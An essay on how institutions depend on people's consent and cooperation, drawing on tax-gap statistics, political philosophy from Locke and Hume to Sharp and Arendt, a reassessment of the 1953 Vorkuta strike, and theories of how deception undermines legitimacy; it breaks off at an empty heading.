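# Consent and Cooperation as the Basis of Institutional Power

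## What consent, legitimacy and compliance mean

The phrase "consent of the governed" has two meanings. In moral philosophy, it means that a government may rightly rule only people who have agreed to its rule. In the study of power, it means that a government can rule only while enough people obey its orders, do its work and pay its bills. People can keep a government running that they never agreed to, and a government with a moral right to rule can fall because its officials stop working. The second meaning also applies to companies, churches and armies, and it raises the practical question of when people stop cooperating.

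### What a tax office needs from people

Tax authorities depend on many people's compliance and, unlike most institutions, publish estimates of how much those people withhold. In its yearly *Tax gaps* (2026), the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), estimates that £924.4 billion in tax was due for 2024–25 and that it collected 93.6% of this, leaving a "tax gap" of £59.2 billion. In the United States, the federal tax authority, the IRS (2024), projected that people paid about 85% of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, and that late payment and enforcement raised the share to 86.9%. "Voluntarily" here means only that the money arrived before anyone pursued it, so the 85% includes tax paid out of fear of an audit.

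Tax collection relies on taxpayers to report what they owe before they pay it. Of the $696 billion that Americans failed to pay on time for 2022, the IRS attributed $539 billion to returns filed on time that understated the tax. Another $94 billion was reported correctly but not paid on time, and $63 billion was owed by people who filed no return on time. The IRS therefore loses far more to understated returns than to open refusal to pay. One taxpayer's refusal costs it only that person's bill, but a one-percentage-point rise in voluntary compliance across the country would bring in about $46 billion.

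Employers collect much of the tax. Under Britain's Pay As You Earn system (PAYE), they deduct income tax from wages before paying employees and send it to the tax authority, HMRC. More tax goes unpaid when people assess themselves. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) put the gap under self-assessment at 12.6% of the tax due for 2022–23, and at 24.3% for the self-employed and small partnerships. The self-assessment gap was larger than the gap for employers in every year of the series. American figures show the same pattern. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal policy group in Washington, gives a misreporting rate of only 1% in 2014–2016 for wages and similar income where employers both withheld the tax and reported the pay. If employers stopped doing this, tax authorities would have to collect from each worker separately. Some workers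 would pay as reliably as before, but it is hard to estimate how many from the self-employed, whose tax affairs are more complicated as well as harder to check.

Tax officials find what taxpayers leave out of their returns. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) credits the authority's interventions with £48 billion that would otherwise have gone unpaid, and the British government is paying for 5,500 more compliance staff and 2,400 more debt staff. A walkout by these officials would therefore put tens of billions of pounds a year at risk, plus whatever more taxpayers withheld once the checks stopped.

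Judges and police officers are rarely involved in collecting taxes. They matter directly for the few people who contest a debt or block a bailiff at the door, and indirectly for everyone who pays expecting that the tax office would win such a dispute. The tax-gap estimates don't measure how much revenue would be lost if courts or police refused to cooperate. That loss could be larger than the loss from any other refusal, because every other demand the office makes depends on their cooperation.

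These estimates are a poor measure of refusal to pay. HMRC attributes 35% of the gap to a failure to take reasonable care, 16% to error and only 12% to evasion. Even a large and well-staffed authority knows only roughly how much tax goes unpaid, and less about why. HMRC first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8%, then at 5.7%, and now at 6.6%.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

Normative legitimacy is an institution's actual right to rule, whatever people believe. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among the governed that the institution has the right to decide and that they should obey it. A tax office that secretly overcharges can have full perceived legitimacy until somebody publishes its books. A false rumour can also make the public stop believing in an honest office's right to collect taxes. Both kinds of legitimacy apply to any governing organisation; the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy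 of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* mentions international agencies and municipalities alongside states.

Philosophers disagree about what normative legitimacy requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that John Rawls tied legitimacy to the justification of coercion, while Joseph Raz tied it to the justification of authority. For Raz, a state is a *de facto* authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people acquiesce. It is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do better than they would by their own judgement. For example, a competent tax office can work out a fair share of the cost of roads for someone who wants to pay it but cannot calculate it alone. On Raz's view, this service gives the office's demands their authority. For Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, a sovereign who protects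 people is legitimate however he came to power, so effective and legitimate authority hardly differ.

The German sociologist Max Weber set the question of right aside and studied the belief. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined *Herrschaft*, which his translators render as "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. He then sorted claims to legitimacy by their ground:

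- **Traditional authority** rests on a belief in the sanctity of long-standing custom. Subjects owe personal loyalty to the chief whom custom has put in place, and custom binds the chief too.
- **Charismatic authority** rests on devotion to an exceptional individual. It is fragile: a leader who goes a long time without success, and above all without benefiting the followers, is likely to lose it.
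- **Legal authority** rests on a belief in rules and in the right of office-holders to command under them. People obey the office, and only within its scope. A tax inspector may demand a return but may not demand a dinner.

Weber presented these as pure types that history almost always mixes. A modern tax office is mostly a case of the third.

The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that power is legitimate when people could justify it by their own beliefs, and that merely believing it is legitimate is not enough. The difference matters most when the public is misinformed. The overcharging office is legitimate by Weber's test for as long as everyone trusts it, but not by Beetham's, because it fails standards that its own taxpayers hold.

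### Why people comply

Compliance is doing what an institution requires, whatever the motive. It can occur without either kind of legitimacy. Weber observed that people feign loyalty out of opportunism, obey for material advantage, or submit from weakness because they see no acceptable alternative. Five motives recur in the literature, and different pressures weaken each one.

The first motive is belief. People pay because they think they ought to, and evidence that the institution has no right to the money or has lied about its use can weaken that belief. Fear depends on a credible threat, which in turn depends on functionaries (the officials, clerks, police officers and soldiers who carry out an institution's decisions). People who pay for gain want the refund, the licence or the state pension, and this motive lasts as long as the bargain looks good to them. People who pay from habit do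 so without considering reasons. The Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked in *Of the Original Contract* that obedience becomes so familiar that most people inquire into its cause no more than into the cause of gravity.

The last motive is the expectation that others will comply. Some people are willing to pay if the institution keeps its word and their neighbours pay too, which political scientists call contingent consent. Others obey because they think they would be alone if they refused. Hume described a usurper whose followers may all want him to fall, but who stays safe because none of them knows what the others want. This kind of obedience could collapse quickly, because one visible act of refusal might show people that they are not alone.

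People's motives for obeying also change with time. Hume wrote that after a conquest, people obey more from fear and necessity than from any sense of obligation, but over the years they come to regard the usurper's family as their lawful princes. Their obedience then rests on a belief in the family's legitimacy, although they never consented to its rule.

Weber thought that belief in legitimacy does the most to make rule last. In his view, custom, personal advantage, affection and ideals are not a reliable basis for a system of command, even together, and this belief normally supplies what is missing. He supported this by observing that every system of authority tries to cultivate the belief. That is good evidence that rulers think they need it but weaker evidence that they do, and Weber himself described an exception, discussed below.

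Compliance can be grudging and minimal, whereas cooperation is active help that an institution needs and cannot fully compel, such as reporting, skilled work or honest declaration. Where an employer deducts tax from wages, the employee's motive hardly matters, because someone who despises the government pays as punctually as someone who loves it. Motive matters where the tax office cannot check. If a plumber does a job for cash, only the plumber and the customer know about it, and the office learns of it if one of them reports it. When an institution gets compliance without cooperation, its leaders may see obedience while it still lacks the help it needs to function.

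### Consent as a right and consent as a fact

The best-known statement of the moral doctrine is the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) by the English philosopher John Locke. Locke argued that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. Few people ever give explicit consent, so Locke distinguished two forms. Express consent, an actual promise, makes a person a permanent member of the commonwealth. Tacit consent comes from enjoying any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or "travelling freely on the highway". It obliges a person to obey the laws only while the enjoyment lasts, and it does not make them a member. A landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell the land, leave and join another state.

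Tax is a hard case for this doctrine, since people must pay taxes they never voted for. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, from a course on political philosophy, gives Locke's reply that people who choose to live in a society tacitly agree to obey the tax laws a majority passes. But Locke also held that a government that oversteps natural law is illegitimate, whatever people have agreed to.

Hume argued that most people do not choose their government. He held that people can consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and those born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth. Most of them also cannot leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to emigrate. Hume wrote that saying such a person consents by staying is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining aboard a ship,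 even though he was carried on asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning.

Locke had already insisted that children are not born subjects and may choose their government when they come of age. This makes them legally free to leave, but Hume's point was that leaving is hard. That is a strong objection to the claim that residence proves agreement, but a weaker one to the claim that real consent would be a good foundation for government. Hume himself called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation, and added that it had very seldom existed.

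In the same essay, though, Hume granted much of the factual claim. One man's natural force is only his strength and courage, which could never subject a multitude. The force of fleets and armies is political, because it comes from authority that people already recognise. A ruler can therefore govern without the agreement of the governed in Locke's sense, but still depends on the obedience of many people, starting with the soldiers. In the twentieth century the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory of power on this dependence.

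"Consent" is an awkward word for the obedience that institutions depend on, because it implies agreement, which "compliance" and "cooperation" do not. A conscript who marches because a sergeant would otherwise shoot him hasn't agreed to anything, yet the army depends on his marching. Weber wrote that every true relation of command involves "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", by which he meant any interest in obeying, including ulterior motives. Tax authorities use "voluntary" about as loosely.

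Weber's exception limits the factual claim. He argued that a ruler may be so sure of dominance that even the pretence of legitimacy becomes unnecessary. This can happen when the ruler and the staff share a clear interest against the subjects, and the subjects are helpless. Weber's examples are bodyguards and the Praetorians, the guard of the Roman emperors. Such a ruler depends on the cooperation of fewer people, but he still needs the staff's, and how he justifies himself to them still shapes the system.

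### Refusal

Dependence is the degree to which an institution needs something that a given group can withhold. The tax office depends heavily on employers and very little on any one wage earner. Non-cooperation is the deliberate refusal of obedience, labour, payment, information or custom (buying from a firm or using a service). A shopkeeper who hides takings in protest is non-cooperating, but the taxpayers whose carelessness and mistakes account for half of the British tax gap are not. Defection is the narrower case in which a functionary refuses to carry out orders or changes sides. Examples are an inspector who refuses to send out tax demands and a police officer who joins the crowd outside the tax office.

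Whether a refusal to cooperate harms an institution depends on who refuses, how many refuse at once, what prompted them, and whether the institution can replace them. People put up with high taxes, bad service and harsh penalties for years. Discovering that the institution has deceived them may make them stop cooperating when hardship did not, but it may have little effect if they were complying out of fear and habit all along. The question is therefore when people stop cooperating, and what the belief that an institution has deceived them adds to their other reasons.

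The third part of the question is whether the answer changes when machines do the work. According to Tax Journal's *HMRC's annual report for 2025-26*, HMRC credits AI-enabled analytics with protecting £10 billion of tax in that year, partly by choosing which cases to pursue and partly by analysing documents in bulk. A clerk doing this work can refuse to continue or leak what the files contain. Replacing the clerk with software removes one person who could refuse, but many of the documents the software reads still come from taxpayers and employers.

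## The theory that rulers depend on the ruled

A tax office can lose the help of its clerks, of employers or of taxpayers. Since the sixteenth century, several writers have argued that every ruler is in the same position, and Gene Sharp gave the argument its fullest form in 1973. It has four steps:

1. Ruling takes resources that no ruler has in his own person, such as money, information, skilled work and armed force.
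2. Other people supply these resources by working, paying, informing and fighting.
3. Those people can refuse.
4. If enough of them refuse, and keep refusing when the ruler punishes them, the ruler can no longer rule.

The argument concerns consent as a fact. It applies equally to a rightful government and to a gang that has seized the capital.

### Where the steps come from

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge, set out the whole argument in the *Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1550. He pointed out that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like anyone else. The tyrant can spy on his subjects only with eyes that they lend him, and beat them only with hands that they provide. La Boétie concluded that they don't have to fight him, because if they stop supporting him, he will fall like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

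La Boétie also explained why people rarely refuse to serve a tyrant. Those born under one are used to serving and think it natural. Many also profit. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more under the six hundred. In all, nearly as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from freedom, and those whose help the tyrant needs most would lose the most by refusing.

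David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their governors, and that the governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant both the belief that a government has a right to rule and the belief that it serves one's own interests. He accepted that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their will, but wrote that even such a ruler had to lead his mamelukes or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

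Hume's example separates two claims that the theory tends to treat as one. The first is that every ruler depends on the people who carry his weapons and pass on his orders, which is hard to dispute as long as soldiers are human. The second is that every ruler depends on the population at large. That may be true of only some rulers, and most objections to the theory are directed at this second claim.

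Sharp turned the second step into a list. Sharp (1973), in *Power and Struggle*, the first part of *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, named six sources of a ruler's power:

- Authority is people's voluntary acceptance that the ruler has a right to command. It is enough that they see him as superior, whether or not he is.
- Human resources are the people who obey, cooperate or give special help. Their number matters, and so do their share of the population and the way they organise.
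- Skills and knowledge are what those people can do, and how well it fits what the ruler needs.
- Intangible factors include habits of obedience and a common faith or sense of mission.
- Material resources include property, money, transport and communications.
- Sanctions are the punishments that the ruler can use on his own subjects or on other rulers.

Sharp argued that all six sources of a ruler's power depend on cooperation, even material resources and sanctions. A ruler can own a mine or a prison, but still needs miners to work in the mine and guards to lock the prison doors. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), Sharp counted a ruler's paid "helpers" and agents among the people who can withdraw their cooperation.

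Whether people can refuse depends partly on why they obey. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, lists the seven reasons Sharp gave. Four are habit, fear of punishment, a sense of duty and self-interest. Some people also obey because they identify with the ruler and feel his successes and failures as their own. Some orders fall in a "zone of indifference", where people don't care enough about them to question them. And people who lack self-confidence leave decisions to those who seem born or trained to make them.

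Since any of these reasons for obeying can weaken, Sharp thought that no ruler could count on obedience. He also argued that even terrified subjects choose to obey, because they prefer submitting to suffering the penalty. In that limited sense almost anyone can refuse, but this is no basis for estimating how many people will.

Sharp thought people threaten a ruler only when they actively withdraw their help, not when they merely complain. He expected the ruler's power to shrink roughly in proportion to the help withdrawn, but that cannot be true in general. The British tax authority works normally with more than 6% of tax unpaid, while a government could fall if 6% of its soldiers, stationed in the right places, changed sides.

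### Power and violence

Sharp considered obedience central to political power, a description the German-born American political theorist Hannah Arendt had already rejected. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) objected that if power were the ability to make others obey, nothing could be more powerful than a gun. A robber with a gun gets more reliable obedience than any legislature. She argued that power arises when people act together and so always requires many people, whereas violence requires implements, which, if good enough, can to some extent let a few people act without the support of many.

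This distinction explains why revolutions succeed. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, in some cases within hours, as in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Arendt's other example was the French crisis of May 1968, when President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. She argued that he went because he could not rely on commands alone. He needed the generals' support, and he got it by making concessions.

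Hannah Arendt thought that even the worst regimes depended on support. A totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and stood by one another. These cases are good evidence that rulers depend on the people who help them rule, but much weaker evidence that they need the goodwill of the people they rule, since masters could force their slaves to work.

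Arendt thought that people who withdraw their support can still lose. When Soviet tanks met unarmed crowds in Czechoslovakia in 1968, the tanks prevailed. She thought that Gandhi's strategy would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she held that a ruler who uses violence to destroy people's power cannot use it to create support for himself, which is why occupiers look at once for local collaborators. She also conjectured, plausibly, that Stalin's successors relaxed his terror because his own functionaries saw that it would paralyse the country.

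The last step of the argument therefore needs a qualification. A ruler can lose popular support through mass refusal and still command weapons and people willing to use them.

### Objections to the division into rulers and subjects

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist sympathetic to Sharp, doubted that societies divide neatly into a ruler and his subjects. His main example was capitalism. Factory workers could in principle walk out and start producing for themselves somewhere else, but someone owns the other site, the police would evict them, and their employer would hire replacements. The employer's choices are limited too, because a firm that gives up its profits goes bankrupt. The workers differ in pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and many of them, under the system they might want to overturn, live better than their parents did.

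Bureaucracy also fits poorly into the division between rulers and subjects. Nearly everyone in a government department has both superiors and subordinates, so a middle manager is both a subject and something like a ruler. Technology also affects people's ability to resist. Martin argued that a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to hold out, and that telephones help resisters more than television does, because television carries messages in only one direction.

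He also questioned what happens after people successfully withdraw their support. Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1978–79 largely by nonviolent mass action, which they organised through the bazaars. A new system of centralised repression soon followed, partly because the Shah's bureaucracy and army were still there for the new rulers to use.

Sharp had anticipated some of this. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, he wrote that isolated individuals can rarely cut off a ruler's resources, but that people can do so through groups such as families, churches, towns and occupational associations, which he called "loci of power". A ruler is hardest to control where he has broken up such groups and left people to face him one by one. Martin thought this was still too simple. Workers created trade unions to fight their employers, but many unions later helped keep workers in line, for instance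 by opposing unofficial strikes.

Even so, Martin defended the theory against a stronger attack from the Dutch critic Koen Koch, who had argued that modern states have gathered so many sources of power that losing popular support would hardly hurt them. Martin replied that Koch had left out the state's own staff, although Sharp counted police officers and soldiers among the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Martin also pointed out that Sharp wrote for activists, who often know their own town or workplace well enough to fill in the social structure that the theory omits. This defends the theory as useful but concedes much of the criticism of it as an explanation. The four steps survive, but most of the difficulty is in the third, the claim that people can refuse.

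In a feminist critique, *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, McGuinness (1993) questioned whether "consent" is the right word. She drew on the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that the classic theories of the social contract treated only men as individuals able to consent. Marriage kept women under men's authority, which these theories regarded as natural. On this view, a woman who never had the standing to consent has no consent to withdraw. McGuinness also argued that women who look after children or other dependants cannot use that work as leverage, because a strike would harm the people they care for. She concluded that withdrawing consent would do little to end men's domination of women.

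When a group of peace researchers discussed the article with McGuinness, the British peace campaigner Michael Randle said she had made too much of the word "consent". Sharp also wrote about cooperation and compliance, and he listed fear among the reasons people obey. McGuinness accepted that she should have given Sharp more benefit of the doubt and had paid too little attention to women's capacity for resistance. She stood by her point about care but added that society would be in deep trouble if women collectively stopped looking after the young. Her example supports both sides, because society depends on the people who raise its children as much as on anyone, yet few workers find it harder to strike.

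### Rulers who want nothing from their victims

Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer raised a different objection in 1975, as McGuinness recounts. They argued that some rulers' aims require no cooperation from the people they harm. An invader may want only land or minerals, and can kill or drive out the few people who live there. In a more crowded country, an occupier may bring enough of his own people to run it. They cited Norway in the Second World War, where the occupying power had about one soldier for every ten inhabitants.

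In the discussion with McGuinness, Howard Clark gave Kosovo as an example of rulers not needing the cooperation of the ruled. Albanians made up 90% of its population and were refusing to cooperate with their Serbian rulers. Walter Stein added that a government that wants a territory without its inhabitants may turn to ethnic cleansing. The victims cannot put pressure on such a government by withdrawing their labour.

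One reply to Lipsitz and Kritzer is that an invader still needs his own soldiers, drivers and taxpayers. McGuinness granted this, but observed that it gives the leverage to those people and not to the invader's victims. If the soldiers refuse to fight, the invasion may fail and the victims benefit, but the victims cannot order the soldiers to refuse. Lipsitz and Kritzer's objection is therefore a serious challenge to the claim that rulers depend on everyone they rule, but it does not affect Hume's point about the guards.

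The peace researcher Ralph Summy revised the theory to address this difficulty. In *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent* (1994), he argued that the outcome of nonviolent action turns on whether the opponent depends on the resisters. If there is such dependence, they can succeed against even the cruellest regime, but without it or some other tie, their campaign will fail. Summy was disputing the common view that nonviolent action works against a fairly mild opponent, such as the British in India, and fails against a brutal one.

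Summy's idea of dependence is wider than the usual one. It includes an opponent's material need for something the resisters can withhold. A government that needs coal, for example, has to deal with its miners even if it despises them. Summy also includes the opponent's sense of "self in the other", meaning that he recognises the resisters as people like himself. An official who feels for the miners may therefore give way even if he has no use for coal.

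Summy's revision also explains why brutality seems to defeat nonviolence. In a chapter in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence*, he noted that a ruler can be just as ruthless towards people he doesn't need as towards people he considers subhuman, and that these are usually the same people. Rulers may therefore be most brutal where they don't depend on their victims. A proper test would compare equally brutal rulers who needed their victims to different degrees.

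People without leverage may still reach someone who has it. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung called this "the great chain of nonviolence". If the social distance between oppressor and oppressed is too great, the oppressed appeal to somebody closer to the oppressor, who may in turn appeal to somebody closer still. Summy extended the idea to cases where the missing link is material need. He gave two American examples:

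- The American government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists. It did need voters at home, a functioning army in the field and a younger generation that accepted its values, and opposition to the war spread through all three.
- Black people in the American South had little hold over the white authorities there. They won over white liberals and black voters in the North, who put pressure on the national government, which put pressure on the South.

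The civil rights case is the better example, though Summy probably underrates the leverage black Southerners had. In Montgomery, Alabama, most of the bus company's passengers were black, and they boycotted its buses for over a year in 1955–56. Yet a federal court ruling ended segregation on the buses, which fits the idea of a chain. Vietnam is a weak example of nonviolence because the communists were also fighting a war, and American deaths helped turn voters and conscripts against it.

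An opponent can break a chain by replacing the people in the middle. Summy's example is a strike in a Soviet labour camp.

### The Vorkuta strike of 1953

Vorkuta was a coal-mining centre in the Soviet Arctic, where prisoners did much of the digging. In the summer of 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, many of them stopped work. According to Summy's chapter, Russian guards sympathised with them, slipped in supplies and carried leaflets from camp to camp. The authorities replaced these guards with soldiers from the Soviet far east who spoke no Russian, and the strike eventually collapsed. The story illustrates very neatly how rulers depend on the ruled, but several of Summy's details are wrong.

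In his draft paper *Resistance and the Everyday*, the historian Barenberg reconstructs the strike from Soviet archives and prisoners' memoirs. He describes a much smaller and shorter event.

| | Summy's chapter | Barenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners on strike | 250,000 | 15,604 at the peak |
| Duration | More than three months | 19 July to 1 August |
| Why it ended | Shortages of food and fuel | An ultimatum, then gunfire in one camp section |
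| Concessions | Some, after the return to work | Several, from 24 July, during the strike |

The 15,604 strikers came from six of the seventeen sections of the Rechlag camp. They made up about 40% of its prisoners and about a fifth of all prisoners in the Vorkuta area, which implies that the area held roughly 78,000. Summy's figure is more than three times that total. Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database reports four camps on strike with three to four thousand prisoners in each, or 12,000 to 16,000 strikers, which is close to the archival number.

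Witnesses disagreed about when the strike ended. Dunayevskaya (1954) relayed the account of Gerland, a prisoner in a women's camp, who said the strike was still going on when she left on 5 August. Her account conflicts with the archives by only days and does not support a three-month strike. Historians also treat Vorkuta as one of several camp strikes in a single summer. *The great strikes of 1953 in Soviet labor camps* (Graziosi, 1992) discusses it together with those at Noril'sk and Karaganda.

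There is little evidence for the change of guards. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives a similar account, in which other troops replaced Russian-speaking ones, but it lists Sharp's 1973 book among its sources and may not be independent of the literature that Summy used. Time magazine reported that "a detachment of Russian guards" surrounded the camp on 31 July, although "Russian" may only mean Soviet. Barenberg's account of how the strike ended does not include a change of guards. The authorities may well have moved some soldiers, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that this broke the strike.

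The archival account is still a good test of the theory. The strike began when 350 prisoners who had recently arrived from another camp refused to leave for the mine and demanded a visit from the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The camp director usually dealt with unrest by removing the ringleaders. Barenberg suggests that this was much harder when entire barracks refused at once. The director asked Moscow for instructions and waited until 24 July for an answer, which included a list of concessions. Prisoners would work nine hours a day, write home once a month instead of twice a year, meet their relatives and take the numbers off their clothes. More sections joined the strike after hearing about the concessions, and work stopped at four mines and a power station under construction.

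Prisoners in one of the country's harshest camps had thus won concessions within five days. Summy's theory would predict this, because the government needed their coal. The timing must also have helped, since Stalin had died in March and the government had just arrested its security chief, Lavrentii Beria, which gave officials reason to be cautious.

The strike ended because the soldiers obeyed orders. The prisoners could stop the mines, but they had no power over the soldiers, whatever language the soldiers spoke. On 31 July, the authorities moved machine guns into plain view at the section where the strike had started, and the prisoners' committee told them to give up to avoid bloodshed. Other sections went back to work over the next two days. In the tenth section, 350 to 400 prisoners blocked the way out. They drove back fifty unarmed guards and then a fire engine, and the troops opened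 fire. By the official count, 42 prisoners died that day, and at least 11 more died later of their wounds.

### Arendt's exception

Arendt saw one way rulers might escape this dependence. She wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs people to carry it out. Only robot soldiers could change that, since they would remove the human factor and might allow one man with a push-button to destroy whomever he pleased. Arendt had some reason to take the idea seriously, because she had read a prediction that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That prediction was far too early, but her argument doesn't depend on the date.

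Hume argued that even a despot had to lead his guards by their opinion. A robot soldier would have no opinions and no interest of its own in the regime, and no prisoner could win its sympathy. If robots replaced the guards, it would no longer be true that every ruler depends at least on his own armed men, a claim that had survived every other objection.

A ruler armed with robots would still depend on people. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the political theorist Roger Berkowitz noted that people must build, program and maintain military drones, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. But he thought that because programmers and electricians don't arrest or kill anyone themselves, they would find it much easier than soldiers and secret agents do to justify their work in a violent state. If so, a ruler with such weapons would depend on people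 who are less likely to refuse.

Arendt's distinction between violence and power suggests a further limit. A push-button that kills would give a ruler the means of violence, but in her terms no amount of violence adds up to power. He could have used it to kill all the prisoners at Vorkuta in an afternoon, but he would still have needed workers to mine the coal.

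## Why deception weakens consent: philosophical and political theories

The prisoners who stopped work at Vorkuta knew how the camp treated them because they lived in it. Most people know far less about the institutions they support. A taxpayer usually has to rely on the government's own account of how it spends her money, so she may be paying for something she would refuse to support if she knew the facts.

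The moral claim about such cases is that consent obtained by deception gives an institution no authority. The causal claim is that people cooperate less when they detect a deception. Suppose a government charges households along a river a yearly levy and promises them walls that can hold back the worst flood in a century. It builds cheap walls that cannot, orders its engineers to certify them, and keeps the difference. If the moral claim is right, the households' agreement never gave the government a right to the money. The causal claim implies only that they will pay less willingly once they find out, which may never happen if no great flood comes.

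### Acceptance that the ruler produced

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, explained why a ruler owes people a justification. He thought that a state's first task is to secure order, safety and the conditions of cooperation, and that a state that terrorises its subjects becomes a source of the insecurity it is meant to end. If a state tells its subjects that they would be wrong to fight back, it claims more than superior force and owes each of them a reason. The citizens of ancient Sparta made no such claim over the Helots, whom they held in slavery. They openly regarded the Helots as enemies, and in at least one period new officials renewed a declaration of war against them. A government that lies to its subjects, by contrast, accepts that it owes them a justification but gives them a false one.

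Rulers can also drill people into accepting their power. Williams therefore endorsed what he called the critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He thought the principle was hard to apply because it is often unclear what "produced" means. For example, state schools teach children that their country's elections are fair. If the elections are fair, it would be odd to discount an adult's acceptance of the result because she first heard at school that they were.

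One response to the difficulty is to ask what people would accept under other conditions. The political theorist Glen Newey explains in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams's test was whether the ruled would still accept their rulers' right to rule if they were not subject to force. In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams had framed the test as whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. The voter who learns that the state wrote her textbook can look at how officials count the votes and keep her belief, but the river households would give theirs up if they learned who had ordered the certificates.

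The principle does not cover every falsehood. If a newspaper with no ties to the government invents a story that makes the government popular, the government's power did not produce the resulting acceptance, even though readers are as misled as they would be if the government had invented the story.

### Justifications that people could know about

The American philosopher John Rawls set a stricter standard, the publicity condition, as part of his account of a "well-ordered society". *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), a chapter in *Secret Government*, discusses this account. In a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and people can see that the main institutions satisfy them. Rawls wanted a society that could remain stable without anyone being deluded about it. His condition rules out Plato's "noble lie", the myth that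 a god put gold into the souls of rulers and baser metals into everyone else's.

Immanuel Kant had proposed a similar test. He distrusted any maxim that a person must keep secret for it to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity notes that his test is hypothetical, since it concerns what an ideal, rational public would accept and doesn't require anyone to announce anything. The levy fails this test because no rational household would pay for strong walls knowing it would get weak ones. Some secrecy passes the test. For example, a tax office cannot announce whom it will audit next year without defeating the audits, but it can tell everyone that it audits without warning.

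Rawls's condition is very demanding, since no real country has citizens who all accept the same principles of justice. It describes a fully just society, and a government could fall well short of it and still have a right to collect taxes. Williams also objected that Rawls treats political theory as applied morality. He argued that his own demand for justification comes from politics itself, because anyone who claims authority over others already owes them a justification.

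David Beetham, who rejected Weber's view that belief in legitimacy is enough, offered a test that ordinary governments can pass. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, gave three conditions, each of which a government can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Rulers acquire and use their power according to established rules.
- Beliefs that rulers and subjects share can justify those rules, including some conception of a common interest that the power serves.
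- Subjects, or at least the most important of them, express consent in acts that their society recognises, such as voting, swearing an oath or negotiating an agreement.

On this account, obedience alone is not consent, because force can produce it. Motive matters little, since someone who votes or signs a contract purely for her own advantage has still bound herself. The river households may therefore have consented in Beetham's sense by voting for the government that proposed the levy. But a levy that serves only the people who collect it fails the second condition, and false certificates probably also break the law.

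### A deception that nobody discovers

Suppose that no great flood comes for two hundred years and nobody inspects the walls. The households keep paying, so they still consent in fact, but it is harder to say whether the government has any right to the money.

The levy still fails Williams's test, because the test depends on what the households would think if they understood, not on whether they ever do. It also fails Rawls's condition, since people cannot publicly know that an arrangement is fair when it isn't. Beetham similarly argued that Britain's electoral system was losing legitimacy because seats increasingly diverged from votes in a country that believed in representation. This weakness existed before people publicly acknowledged it. Beetham also objected that if legitimacy were only belief, poor public relations would explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in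 1989.

Contract law suggests a different answer. In English law, fraud makes a contract voidable, so it stands until the deceived party finds out and cancels it. By analogy, the households' consent would stand until somebody discovered the truth. But courts can also make a fraudster pay compensation, which is hard to explain if he was entitled to the money until the fraud was discovered, so the analogy supports the moral claim more than it first seems to.

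A benevolent lie is harder to judge. A founding myth might keep two hostile peoples at peace for generations. If they would still be glad to have believed it after learning the truth, Williams's test might allow the myth, but Rawls's condition would not, because the peace depends on a delusion. The two philosophers' standards differ mainly on whether every deception spoils consent or only those that people would resent.

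Undiscovered lies also limit what evidence can show about the causal claim. Researchers can study only deceptions that somebody found out, so they cannot count the stable governments that rest on lies nobody has noticed. Williams argued that one reason to protect free speech is that citizens need to know whether the state's justification is any good. He added that when people come to see such justifications as myths, their situation approaches plain coercion. He was describing how their position looks to them, and they may keep obeying if the coercion is strong enough.

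### Contingent consent

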